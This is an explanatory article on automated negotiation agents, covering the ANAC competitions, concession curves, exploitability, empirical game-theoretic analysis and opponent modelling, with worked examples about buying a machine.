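# What automated negotiation competitions teach about the robustness of language-model negotiators

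## How automated negotiation works and when a negotiator is exploitable

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which computer programs make and answer offers for the people or firms they represent. Two programs might settle the price and delivery date of an order, the terms of a network service or the rate for a truckload of freight. Researchers have built such programs since the 1990s, and since 2010 they have entered them in a yearly tournament between teams, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Its early agents were programmed negotiators, whose offers came from hand-written rules, search or a small trained policy. More recently, people have also used language-model negotiators, whose offers and messages come from a large language model, and some of these now face counterparts built to exploit them.

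*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes early negotiating agents designed for British Telecom's process of preparing a quotation for a customer's network. The customer-service agent had to buy a credit check on the customer from one of several vetting agents, and the two sides bargained over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. Neither side knew how the other valued these terms, what constraints the other faced, or whether any deal would be acceptable to both, and much of the difficulty of automated negotiation comes from this lack of information.

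### Offers, utilities and a reference deal

Most of the research uses the alternating-offers protocol, in which one agent proposes a complete deal and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or walks away. They take turns until one accepts or walks away, or a deadline passes. With three or more parties, each agent in turn may accept the latest offer or replace it with a new one, and everyone must accept an offer for it to become a deal.

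Economists studied this protocol before programmers did. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If each round of delay costs each player a fixed amount, and the player who proposes first has the lower cost, that player gets the whole pie. The players can work this out because they know each other's costs. Agents like British Telecom's lack this knowledge, so Faratin and colleagues concluded that an agent cannot optimise a function it does not know and has to search for a deal by making offers and watching the replies.

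A small invented example fixes the vocabulary. A workshop wants to buy a machine. Two issues are open: the price, which can be low, middle or high, and the delivery, which can be fast or slow. That makes six possible deals. Each side scores every value of an issue between 0 and 1, gives each issue a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up:

$$u(\omega) = \sum_j w_j \, e_j(\omega_j)$$

Here $\omega$ is a deal, $w_j$ is the weight of issue $j$ and $e_j(\omega_j)$ is the score of the deal's value for that issue. The result is the deal's utility for that side. The buyer is in a hurry and puts a weight of 0.6 on delivery and 0.4 on price. The seller puts 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery. The buyer gives a score of 1 to a low price and to fast delivery, while the seller gives a score of 1 to a high price and to slow delivery. Both score the middle price at 0.5, and each scores its remaining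 values at 0. The possible deals and the two sets of preferences together form the domain.

Each side also has a reservation value, the utility it receives if they make no deal. Suppose the buyer's is 0.3, because it could buy from another supplier, and the seller's is 0.2.

| Deal | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | On the Pareto frontier | Product of gains over reservation values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
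| Low price, fast | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes | seller refuses |
| Middle price, fast | 0.80 | 0.35 | yes | 0.075 |
| High price, fast | 0.60 | 0.70 | yes | 0.150 |
| Low price, slow | 0.40 | 0.30 | no | 0.010 |
| Middle price, slow | 0.20 | 0.65 | no | buyer refuses |
| High price, slow | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes | buyer refuses |

A deal lies on the Pareto frontier if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. A low price with slow delivery is not on the frontier, because both sides would do better with the middle price and fast delivery. Two agents that haggle over price alone could easily agree to such a deal.

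The frontier still leaves four deals, and researchers often use the Nash bargaining solution to pick one of them as a fair reference. This is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their reservation values, which in the example is the high price with fast delivery. If the buyer found a better alternative supplier and its reservation value rose to 0.55, the product for that deal would fall to 0.025, below the 0.0375 for the middle price with fast delivery, and the reference would move in the buyer's favour. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler version that multiplies the raw utilities. It picks the same deal in the original example but ignores the buyer's improved alternative. Calculating either version requires both utility functions, so each agent has to guess the other side's.

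### The parts of an agent

Programmed negotiators differ a great deal in their code, but most have the same parts. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues separated 21 agents from the 2010 to 2012 competitions into a bidding rule, an acceptance rule and, in many cases, an opponent model, which is a running estimate of the counterpart's preferences or strategy.

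When an offer arrives, the agent adds it to the record and updates the opponent model. The bidding rule then sets a target utility and collects the deals that are worth about that much to the agent. Several deals usually qualify, so the agent uses the opponent model to choose the one the opponent is likely to value most. Finally, the acceptance rule compares the opponent's offer with the counter-offer the agent is about to send, and accepts if the opponent's offer is good enough. Preparing the counter-offer first lets the agent refuse anything worse than what it was about to ask for.

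Examining an agent's components separately also explains some odd results. A tournament score combines the effects of all the components, so, as Baarslag and colleagues point out, an agent may predict its counterpart's preferences very well and still score badly because it concedes far too quickly.

### How fast to concede

The simplest bidding rules look only at the clock. The agent keeps an aspiration level, the lowest utility it will propose or accept at a given moment, and lowers it as the deadline approaches:

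$$\text{aspiration}(t) = u_{\min} + \left(1 - (t/T)^{1/\beta}\right)(u_{\max} - u_{\min})$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time elapsed, $T$ is the deadline, and $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ are the utilities at which the agent starts and ends. The parameter $\beta$ controls how early the agent concedes. Agents with $\beta$ below 1 concede late and are called Boulware agents, while those with $\beta$ above 1 concede early and are called Conceders. For an agent that starts at 1 and ends at 0.4, the aspiration level changes as follows.

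| Share of time elapsed | Boulware, β = 0.2 | Linear, β = 1 | Conceder, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Halfway through the negotiation, the Boulware agent has given up $0.5^{5} \approx 0.03$, or 3%, of the distance between its two limits, while the Conceder has given up $0.5^{0.5} \approx 0.71$, or 71%. If the buyer of the machine used the Conceder's settings, it would settle for the high price with fast delivery, worth 0.60, after 44% of the time had passed. With the Boulware settings, it would not accept that deal until 92% of the time had passed.

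The formula is old but still in use. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) applies the same family of curves to a freight broker and chooses $\beta$ by the percentage spread in the rates. The broker uses a Conceder curve ($\beta = 3$) when the spread is at most 4%, a Boulware curve ($\beta = 0.4$) when it is above 8%, and a straight line in between.

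A hardliner concedes little or nothing, regardless of the time left. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a pure version as a baseline, which always asks for its own best deal. This can do very well against a Conceder, but two hardliners with opposed interests never agree. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a strong ANAC entrant of that name that makes no special late concession to a hardliner. The reasoning is that hardliners depend on opponents who give way, so a failed negotiation hurts a hardliner's tournament result more than ChargingBoul's.

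Tit-for-tat strategies concede when the counterpart concedes and stop when it stops, so a hardliner cannot win concessions from them by refusing to move. Concessions are hard to measure, however, because the counterpart's utility function is private. A tit-for-tat agent has to decide what counts as a concession, and a counterpart may offer something that looks generous but barely reduces its own utility.

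### What makes a strategy exploitable

A strategy is exploitable when a counterpart that knows the strategy can push its user well below a fair reference outcome. An agent may do well against a hundred counterparts that know nothing about it but lose badly to one that has read its code or met it often enough to see the pattern. Vente and colleagues similarly define robustness as how easily an adversary that switches tactics can exploit an agent. They also report from earlier work that predictability makes users trust an agent but lets adversaries exploit it.

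Testing a strategy against this definition means finding the best response to it, the strategy that earns the most against it, and checking how much the original strategy's user gets. Suppose the seller of the machine starts with an aspiration level of 1 and ends at 0.3, just above its reservation value. A buyer that knows this refuses everything except the middle price with fast delivery. If the seller is a Conceder with $\beta = 2$, its aspiration level drops to 0.35 after 86% of the time, and it accepts. If it is a Boulware agent with $\beta = 0.2$, it accepts after 98.5% of the time. In both cases the seller gets 0.35, half of the 0.70 that the Nash bargaining solution would give it. Conceding later doesn't help against a buyer willing to wait, because $\beta$ determines when the seller concedes, while $u_{\min}$ determines how far.

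Discounting late deals changes this. Somewhat surprisingly, it can protect the Conceder from exploitation but not the tougher Boulware seller. Suppose a deal's value shrinks over time by a factor $\delta^{t/T}$ with $\delta = 0.5$, so that an agreement at the deadline is worth half as much as an immediate one. Against the Conceder, the buyer can get the high price with fast delivery after 18% of the time, worth 0.53 after discounting, or wait for the middle price and get only 0.44, so it takes the early deal. Against the Boulware seller, the two deals become available at 84% and 98.5% of the time and are worth 0.33 and 0.40, so the buyer waits. Most of the delay has already happened by then, and waiting for the second deal reduces a deal's value by less than a tenth. A tough negotiator can therefore still be exploitable, and the rules of the negotiation affect both how tough and how exploitable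 it is.

A negotiator can fail its user in several ways, which call for different measurements.

- It can accept a bad deal. The seller above does so relative to the reference outcome. A worse case is a deal below the reservation value, such as a buyer taking the middle price with slow delivery for 0.20 when walking away was worth 0.30.
- It can miss a good deal, either by ending without agreement when both sides had something to gain, or by settling for a deal that lies off the Pareto frontier.
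- It can give away private information. A seller that lets slip how low it will go has told the buyer which offer to wait for.

Remedies for exploitation can also block deals that would help both sides. Raising the seller's floor from 0.3 to 0.7 stops the patient buyer. But if the buyer's reservation value were 0.65, the buyer would refuse both of the deals that still satisfied the seller, the high price with fast delivery and the high price with slow delivery. The new floor also rules out the middle price with fast delivery, which would have left each side 0.15 above its reservation value. Secrecy can block good deals too. The agents in the example reach the frontier only if the seller learns that the buyer cares more about speed than price, so a buyer that conceals everything protects itself from exploitation but also hides the trade that would help both. A sensible negotiator wants to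 reveal its priorities but not its limits, though even priorities can help an opponent decide what to charge for.

The usual statistics detect some of these failures better than others. The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, reflects only breakdowns, so an agent that accepts every offer has a perfect rate. Average utility reflects both bad deals and missed deals but does not distinguish between them. A leak may not affect either statistic until the agent meets a counterpart that can exploit it.

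### Tournament averages and empirical equilibria

Nobody can calculate the best response to a complicated agent by hand, so researchers estimate it. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys the standard method. In a simulator, each agent in a set bargains many times with every other agent and with a copy of itself. The researchers average the results of each pairing into a payoff table. They then treat the table as a game in which each of two people picks an agent to negotiate for them, and look for an empirical equilibrium, which is a choice of agents where neither side would earn more by switching to another tested agent. The gain available from switching is called regret, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

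This can give a different answer from a tournament, which ranks agents by their average. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) includes a payoff table for the 19 agents in ANAC's 2022 main league, with each entry averaged over 2,500 sessions. The excerpt below shows the effect with three of those agents: ChargingBoul; MiCRO, which offers its next-best deal each time the counterpart makes a new offer; and ThirdAgent, a weaker entrant. Each row gives one agent's average utility against the agent named at the top of each column.

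| | against ChargingBoul | against MiCRO | against ThirdAgent | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.841 |
| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.771 |
| ThirdAgent | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.648 | 0.613 |

ChargingBoul wins a tournament among the three by a clear margin because it scores 0.918 against ThirdAgent. But the best reply to ChargingBoul is MiCRO, which earns 0.822 against it, while a second ChargingBoul would earn 0.809. MiCRO is also the best reply to itself, so if both sides choose it, neither has a reason to change. No other pair of choices in this table has that property, leaving aside the option of choosing at random.

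The importance of that 0.918 depends on how often negotiators will meet ThirdAgent. If all other counterparts used MiCRO, ThirdAgent would have to make up about 22% of encounters before ChargingBoul became the better choice. A tournament average weights all entrants as if they were equally likely to turn up. Renting doubts that they are, because people are unlikely to keep using agents that have just lost. The equilibrium depends on the assumption that everyone knows the table and chooses rationally from it, which Renting also calls disputable.

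The table also indicates how exploitable each agent is. A counterpart that knew it faced ThirdAgent would choose ChargingBoul, leaving ThirdAgent's user with 0.614. Against a counterpart that chose its best response in the same way, a user of ChargingBoul would get 0.764 and a user of MiCRO 0.820. These figures depend on which agents are on the list. Wellman and colleagues stress that an empirical game normally covers a small part of the possible strategies and rests on noisy averages. An equilibrium among three agents, or 19, shows that no other agent on the list does better against the chosen agent than a copy of it does. A new agent written to exploit the chosen one may still succeed, and this limit matters most to anyone who wants to know how a negotiator will fare against a determined adversary.

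### The competition since 2010

Most of the agents on which researchers have tried these methods come from ANAC, whose organisers have repeatedly changed the task to expose new weaknesses, a history that Renting traces. From 2010 to 2012 two agents bargained in independent sessions, and each agent's utility was a weighted sum over the issues. In 2013 agents could store information between sessions, though they did not know whom they were facing. The 2014 edition withdrew that option and used domains with around $10^{30}$ possible deals and utilities that were no longer sums over the issues. From 2015 to 2018 three agents negotiated at once (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*), and in 2017 and 2018 an agent could learn over six repetitions against the same opponents in the same scenario. Other leagues appeared from 2017, for supply chains, the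 board game Diplomacy and bargaining with people, and the main competition became the Automated Negotiation League (ANL). In 2019 and 2020 the main league returned to two parties but gave agents only partial knowledge of their own user's preferences. In 2021 and 2022 agents had to learn from repeated meetings with the other entrants. ANAC (2026) expects to run its 18th edition in August 2027 with the main league, a supply-chain league, a league in which agents bargain with humans using text as well as offers, and a new league in which an agent and a human negotiate as a team.

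### What changes with a language model

A programmed negotiator receives an offer as a list of values and calculates what it is worth. A language-model negotiator typically receives free text, which may contain an offer, a reason, a threat, a question or a false claim about another buyer. Vente and colleagues list what an agent must do once messages can carry arguments: work out what each message means, decide whether to believe it, compose its own arguments and, in many designs, revise its beliefs. Older systems needed separate components for these tasks, while a language model can attempt them all as it writes its reply. A language model also usually lacks an explicit utility function. The user describes preferences in a prompt ("we need the machine quickly, and the middle price would be fine"), and the model has to infer the trade-offs from the wording, perhaps differently from one turn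 to the next. It may therefore have no number to compare an offer with when deciding whether to accept. It can also disclose a reservation value in a single sentence, which a program confined to structured offers cannot do. Free text also allows prompt injection, text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. Experimenters still need utilities to measure exploitability, so they commonly put a scoring table in the prompt and use it to grade the final deal, which means they are testing bargaining with unusually clear preferences. Designers can also keep the arithmetic outside the model. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* does this by computing the broker's offers from the concession formula.

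## When and how much to concede in the competitions of 2010 to 2013

In ANAC's first four editions, agents negotiated in pairs without access to each other's preferences or strategies. Each designer had to decide when and how far the agent would lower its demands, and the four winners made different choices.

Seven teams from five universities entered in 2010, and Agent K, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, won. It calculated a new target utility for each offer. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, give the formula:

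$$U_t = 1 - (1 - E_{\max}(t))\,t^{\alpha}$$

Time $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ controls the speed of concession. $E_{\max}(t)$ is Agent K's estimate of the best offer it will get from its opponent, based on the average and variance of the offers so far. If that estimate stays at 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 3, Agent K's target is 0.95 halfway through, 0.71 after 90% of the time and 0.6 at the deadline. The curve resembles a Boulware agent's, except that its end point depends on the opponent's offers instead of being fixed in advance by the designer.

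HardHeaded, from Delft University of Technology, won in 2011, the first year in which some deals lost value over time. It followed a preset concession schedule and used its opponent model only to choose among offers it valued about equally. When deals lost value over time, it began as a Boulware agent and later switched to conceding quickly. In 2012 the organisers added private reservation values, and the winner was CUHKAgent, by Jianye Hao and Ho-fung Leung of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) reports that CUHKAgent used a method based on reinforcement learning to make its proposals as acceptable as possible without letting the opponent exploit it. Fawkes won in 2013 with an opponent model and a separate concession strategy.

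### Competitors, matchers, conceders and inverters

To compare how agents concede, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, ran each 2010 entrant against two simple opponents. One was a pure hardliner, and the other was a linear agent whose demands fell from its best possible utility to its worst. They measured the entrant's concession rate:

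$$CR = \frac{1 - m}{1 - f}$$

Here $m$ is the lowest utility the entrant asked for during the session, and $f$ is the utility it would get from the opponent's favourite deal. A rate of 0 means that the entrant never conceded, and a rate of 1 means that it lowered its demand to $f$ or below. The final agreement would be a poor measure of concession, because both sides get zero if they fail to agree, however much either conceded.

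Nice or Die, one of the 2011 scenarios, has only three possible deals. Two give one side 1 and the other 0.16, and the third gives each side 0.3. An agent that moves from its favourite deal to the equal one gives up 0.7 of the 0.84 between its best and worst deals. Its concession rate is therefore 0.83, even though it has offered no more than an equal split.

An agent can be one of four types, depending on how much it concedes to each of the two opponents. A competitor concedes little to either, and a conceder gives a lot to both. A matcher concedes to the linear agent but not to the hardliner, and an inverter does the opposite.

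| Agent | Place in 2010 | Concession rate against the linear agent | Concession rate against the hardliner | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent K | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | Competitor |
| Yushu | 2 | 0.11 | 0.95 | Inverter |
| Nozomi | 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Competitor |
| IAMhaggler | 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | Competitor |
| FSEGA | 5 | 0.33 | 0.76 | Inverter |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Competitor |
| Agent Smith | 7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | Conceder |

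None of the entrants was a matcher. The only matcher in the experiment was a simple tit-for-tat agent that the researchers added for comparison. Its rates were 0.42 and 0.01. The researchers suggest that tit-for-tat does poorly in such a tournament because it doesn't take advantage of agents that concede.

The top four agents all conceded little to the linear agent, but their concession rates against the hardliner ranged from 0.18 to 0.95. Toughness alone was not enough to reach the top four, since IAMcrazyHaggler hardly conceded to anyone and came sixth.

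The class boundaries are loose, and Baarslag and colleagues call the grouping "necessarily arbitrary". It also rests on only two scenarios, a deal for bicycle parts and talks on tobacco control, because some agents could not handle the third. Nagoya entered Agent K again in 2011, unchanged, under the name AgentK2. On the eight scenarios of that year's final, its concession rates were 0.23 and 0.44, about twice what they had been, while the rates of the simple clock-based agents changed little. An adaptive agent's class therefore depends partly on the scenarios used to measure it.

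### The 2011 final

Eighteen teams entered in 2011, and each supplied an agent and a scenario. The qualifying round had 16,524 sessions of up to three minutes. The best eight agents advanced to the final, and their teams had two weeks to improve them. The final used eight scenarios from the finalists. Scores excluded sessions between an agent and its own copy. Baarslag and colleagues later repeated the final 30 times to reduce noise and measured the finalists' concession rates on the same scenarios.

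| Agent | Average utility, qualifying | Average utility, final | Concession rate against the linear agent | Concession rate against the hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Gahboninho | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| AgentK2 | 0.702 | 0.681 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
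| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.686 | 0.678 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.706 | 0.617 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The runner-up, Gahboninho, tested its opponent before deciding how tough to be. It lowered its demands to 0.9 over its first few offers and watched the response. If the opponent conceded or seemed to be adapting, Gahboninho gave up almost nothing more. If the opponent was even more stubborn, Gahboninho gave way to avoid an impasse.

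IAMhaggler2011 came third with a more general form of adaptation. Williams, Robu and colleagues designed it to forecast the opponent's future concessions using a statistical technique called Gaussian process regression, and to set its own concessions as a best response to that forecast. It had the highest score in the two scenarios where delay reduced scores the most, but in Nice or Die it averaged 0.300, while HardHeaded averaged 0.571.

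HardHeaded had the best score in only three of the eight scenarios, one of them a tie. In most scenarios the finalists' scores were close together, because both sides could do well. The exceptions were Nice or Die and Energy, where the two sides' interests conflict sharply. In Energy, an electricity distributor and a large customer negotiate cuts in consumption. These two scenarios account for nearly three quarters of HardHeaded's lead over IAMhaggler2011. They also sharply lowered the overall score of ValueModelAgent, which never accepted an offer worth less than 0.7 before discounting. It averaged 0.137 in Nice or Die and 0.037 in Energy.

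### Why no way of conceding stays best

The results of 2010 and 2011 reveal a circular problem. Suppose first that most opponents concede on a fixed schedule. The Boulware, linear and Conceder agents in the 2011 tests all eventually offered the hardliner everything, so a patient opponent could exploit them as the buyer of the machine exploited the seller. Across the 2011 finalists and the simple test agents, concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in utility against the linear agent, and the agents that conceded least got the most utility. But some deals lose value while an agent waits, and some opponents stop conceding before they have given everything away. The best response to a fixed schedule is therefore to estimate where it is heading and adjust, as IAMhaggler2011 tried to do.

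Once most agents adapt in this way, a stubborn agent can exploit them. Its opponents detect that it won't concede and accept a poor deal rather than get none. HardHeaded averaged 0.913 against IAMhaggler2011, which averaged 0.611. Baarslag and colleagues attribute HardHeaded's victory partly to there being enough opponents that would eventually adapt to its demands.

This success gives others a reason to enter stubborn agents too, but stubborn agents do badly against one another. HardHeaded averaged 0.576 against its own copy over all eight scenarios, and it scored zero in the Energy scenario because the two copies never agreed. The finalist that scored highest against HardHeaded was TheNegotiator, with 0.651, and it was also the one that conceded completely to the hardliner. Conceding is therefore the better choice against stubborn opponents, but they can easily exploit an agent that always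 does so.

Baarslag and colleagues compare the Energy scenario to the Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use to study contests over food. A hawk takes the food from a dove, but two hawks injure each other. The best choice is to play the opposite of the opponent's type, so neither type is best against everyone.

As with ChargingBoul, an agent in a tournament also has a reason not to give in to a hardliner, because conceding gives a rival the highest possible score. A user who only wants a good contract has no reason to care about the rival's ranking.

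### The cost of never moving

Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, measured how much pure stubbornness lowers an agent's score in a later ANAC-style tournament. Seventeen agents played 38,080 sessions on 28 scenarios, with a deadline of 60 seconds and no reservation values, so agents scored zero when they failed to agree.

| Agent | Average utility | Agreement rate | Average utility per agreement |
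|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament winner | 0.795 | 92.2% | 0.86 |
| SimpleAgent (second) | 0.756 | 80.1% | 0.94 |
| Boulware | 0.662 | 96.8% | 0.68 |
| Linear | 0.600 | 96.4% | 0.62 |
| Hardliner | 0.496 | 49.6% | 1.00 |

The last column is the average utility divided by the agreement rate. The hardliner got its favourite deal whenever it reached a deal, but it failed to agree in half of its sessions. Only an agent that made random counter-offers had a lower average utility. To match the winner, the hardliner would have had to reach agreement in 79.5% of its sessions. The Boulware agent almost always reached agreement, but on much worse terms than the winner.

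Renting and colleagues' own agent won. They used an optimisation program to choose its settings by testing it on a separate set of 20 opponents and 56 scenarios. The agent made very tough offers. With 0.3 seconds left, it still put about 95% of the weight on its own utility when choosing an offer and 5% on its opponent's estimated interests. But its acceptance rule became easier to satisfy after 92.5% of the time had passed. This suggests that an agent can make very tough offers and still reach agreement often if it becomes more willing to accept offers near the end.

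These figures depend on what agents receive when they fail to agree. If every agent had received 0.35 and behaved as before, the hardliner would have matched the Boulware agent. At about 0.70, it would have matched the winner. These are the most favourable estimates for the hardliner, because its opponents would also have had less reason to concede.

### Conceding with something to fall back on

In *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) calculate how a reservation value should change an agent's concessions. In their example, Bo wants to have dinner with Ace, has time to propose only one restaurant, and has estimated the chance that Ace will accept each one. If Ace refuses, Bo eats a meal from the freezer, which may be worth nothing or 0.2.

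| Proposal | Bo's utility | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected utility, fallback worth 0 | Expected utility, fallback worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Bo should propose fast food, the safe option, if there is no fallback, but should propose sushi if the freezer meal is available, because Bo then loses less from a refusal.

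For several proposals, Bo's expected utility is the sum of each proposal's utility times the chance that Ace accepts it after refusing all the earlier ones, plus the fallback times the chance that Ace refuses everything:

$$EU = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i a_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-a_j) + rv \prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-a_j)$$

In this formula, $u_i$ is the utility of proposal $i$, $a_i$ is the chance that Ace accepts it, and $rv$ is the reservation value. Checking every possible sequence quickly becomes impractical. The researchers' algorithm instead adds the proposal that raises expected utility most, sorts the chosen proposals from best to worst for Bo, and repeats until it has used all the rounds. They prove that this gives the best sequence.

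If Bo has time for two proposals, the algorithm chooses sushi and then fast food without a fallback, but sushi and then Italian with the freezer meal as a fallback. The reservation value therefore affects which acceptable deals Bo should propose, as well as setting the minimum for acceptance. Fast food is still better than the freezer meal, but Bo should no longer propose it.

The proof assumes that Ace's chances of accepting are fixed in advance and don't depend on Bo's earlier proposals. This is reasonable for an opponent that doesn't react to what Bo does. The assumption would fail against Gahboninho, because early concessions would make Gahboninho tougher. Bo's best sequence of proposals would then depend on how Gahboninho interpreted it, and the circular problem would return.

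### Which agents last when others can switch

Baarslag and colleagues explored the circular problem by applying empirical game theory, the method described earlier for finding stable choices from a payoff table, to the eight finalists of 2011. They began with a single negotiation in which each of two people picks a finalist. No pair of choices was stable, and switching led from every starting point to the same cycle among three agents. AgentK2 was the best reply to Nice Tit-for-Tat, Gahboninho was the best reply to AgentK2, and Nice Tit-for-Tat was narrowly the best reply to Gahboninho. HardHeaded, which won the competition, was not in the cycle.

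They then considered tournaments with eight places, each filled by any finalist, with repeats allowed, which gives 6,435 different line-ups. Starting from each line-up, they let one participant at a time make the most profitable switch to another finalist's strategy, counting only statistically significant gains, until no such switch remained or the line-ups began to repeat. The share of starting line-ups that lead to a given end point indicates how easily the field would arrive there.

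| Agents and scenarios available | Where switching leads | Share of starting line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Top three agents, all scenarios | Eight Gahboninho | 92% |
| | Six HardHeaded, two IAMhaggler2011 | 8% |
| All eight agents, all scenarios | Seven Gahboninho, one Nice Tit-for-Tat | 37% |
| | A cycle in which HardHeaded scores highest | 63% |
| All eight agents, Energy only | Seven Gahboninho, one HardHeaded | 100% |
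| All eight agents, Grocery only | Eight IAMhaggler2011 | 54% |
| | A cycle among tougher agents | 46% |

Gahboninho appears in most of the stable results for the full set of scenarios, and the researchers consider it especially robust. In the stable result for the Energy scenario, the single HardHeaded agent scores highest because its seven opponents concede. If a second participant switched to HardHeaded, it would earn less than before, because the two HardHeaded agents would never agree.

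In the Grocery scenario, two housemates with different tastes choose what to buy. Most possible deals are poor for both, so the agents have to explore to find a good one. Tough agents that repeat similar demands can miss it, which favours the more flexible IAMhaggler2011.

### How much depends on who entered

The switching analysis covers only the eight finalists, and even the ordinary rankings depended on which agents competed and in which scenarios. Gahboninho won the qualifying round by a wide margin but lost the final, after ten weaker agents had been eliminated. ValueModelAgent fell from third in the qualifying round to last in the final. The organisers note that the scenarios also changed between rounds and that teams may have modified their agents, so the elimination of the weaker agents may not fully explain the changes in rank.

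If the final had omitted one scenario, Camera, in which a buyer and seller negotiate over a camera, Gahboninho would have won with an average of 0.750 to HardHeaded's 0.740. The teams had mostly submitted small, cooperative scenarios, few of which used discounting. Baarslag and colleagues note that such scenarios favour agents that concede little, because both sides can get a high utility without giving up much.

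*A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports a similar result for 2014. The agent DoNA came second in that year's competition, but all the other agents outperformed it in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios.

In *Algorithm selection in bilateral negotiation*, Ilany and Gal responded to this variation by building an agent that chose a strategy for each new scenario instead of relying on a single one. The agent predicted from the scenario's structure which of several existing strategies would do best. It outperformed all the finalists of a recent ANAC.

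## Learning what the opponent wants from its offers

Ilany and Gal's agent could inspect each scenario before bargaining began, but an agent has to infer its opponent's preferences and plans from the offers it receives. Programs provide plenty of this evidence. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) reports that they may exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute, while two people may exchange only about ten. The paper surveys opponent models published from 1997 to 2014 and finds that agents use them to estimate four things.

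| What the agent estimates | What it can do with the estimate | What the usual methods assume |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Choose offers that cost it little and please the opponent | The opponent gives up least on what matters most to it |
| Concession schedule | Plan its own concessions in response | The schedule follows a known formula, or its past trend continues |
| Acceptance threshold | Ask for as much as the opponent will still accept | The opponent slows down near its limit, and would accept anything it has offered |
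| Deadline | Stall until the opponent runs short of time and gives way | The schedule follows a known formula |

Acceptance thresholds and deadlines are especially hard to estimate. The oldest and most popular method for estimating a reservation price, by Zeng and Sycara, starts with a list of possible prices and their probabilities, taken from past negotiations. After each offer, the agent raises the probability of the prices that fit it best, assuming that opening offers are usually far from the limit. The survey's methods for estimating reservation values or deadlines all handle only one issue, such as price, and most assume the agent already knows the general form of the opponent's schedule.

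Even then, several answers can fit the same offers. An opponent that concedes in a straight line from 1 to 0.4 over an hour makes the same demands during that hour as one heading for 0.1 over an hour and a half. A Boulware agent reveals still less. With $\beta = 0.2$, an agent that will end at 0.4 and one that will end at 0 demand 0.98 and 0.97 halfway through. The difference becomes obvious only late in the session. After 90% of the time, they demand 0.65 and 0.41.

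When a negotiation covers several issues, some researchers estimate the chance that the opponent will accept each possible deal. Oshrat and colleagues did this for human opponents by pooling the offers people had made or accepted in earlier negotiations and extending the pattern to other deals. Predicting future offers is harder, because the opponent may change its behaviour in response to the agent's own offers. IAMhaggler2011, which forecast its opponent's concessions, reduced the noise by using only the best offer it had received in each short period.

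### Counting what the opponent asks for

Renting reports that most agents in the main ANAC league have concentrated on the opponent's preferences and used a frequency model. Agent Smith, which finished last in 2010, already had one. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) describes the most popular version, which comes from the agent HardHeaded. It scores each value of an issue by dividing the number of times the opponent has offered it by the count for that issue's most frequent value. The issues start with equal weights. After each new offer, the model raises the weight of every issue whose value has not changed since the previous offer, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

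Suppose the seller of the machine makes the five offers below, and the buyer's model adds 0.1 to an issue's weight each time the seller leaves that issue unchanged.

| Offer | Price | Delivery | Seller's true utility | Estimated weight on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Slow | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | High | Slow | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | High | Fast | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Middle | Slow | 0.65 | 0.55 |
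| 5 | Middle | Fast | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The high price appears three times, the middle price twice and the low price never, so their scores are 1, 0.67 and 0. Slow delivery scores 1 and fast delivery 0.67. The final estimated weights are 0.59 on price and 0.41 on delivery, while the seller's real weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

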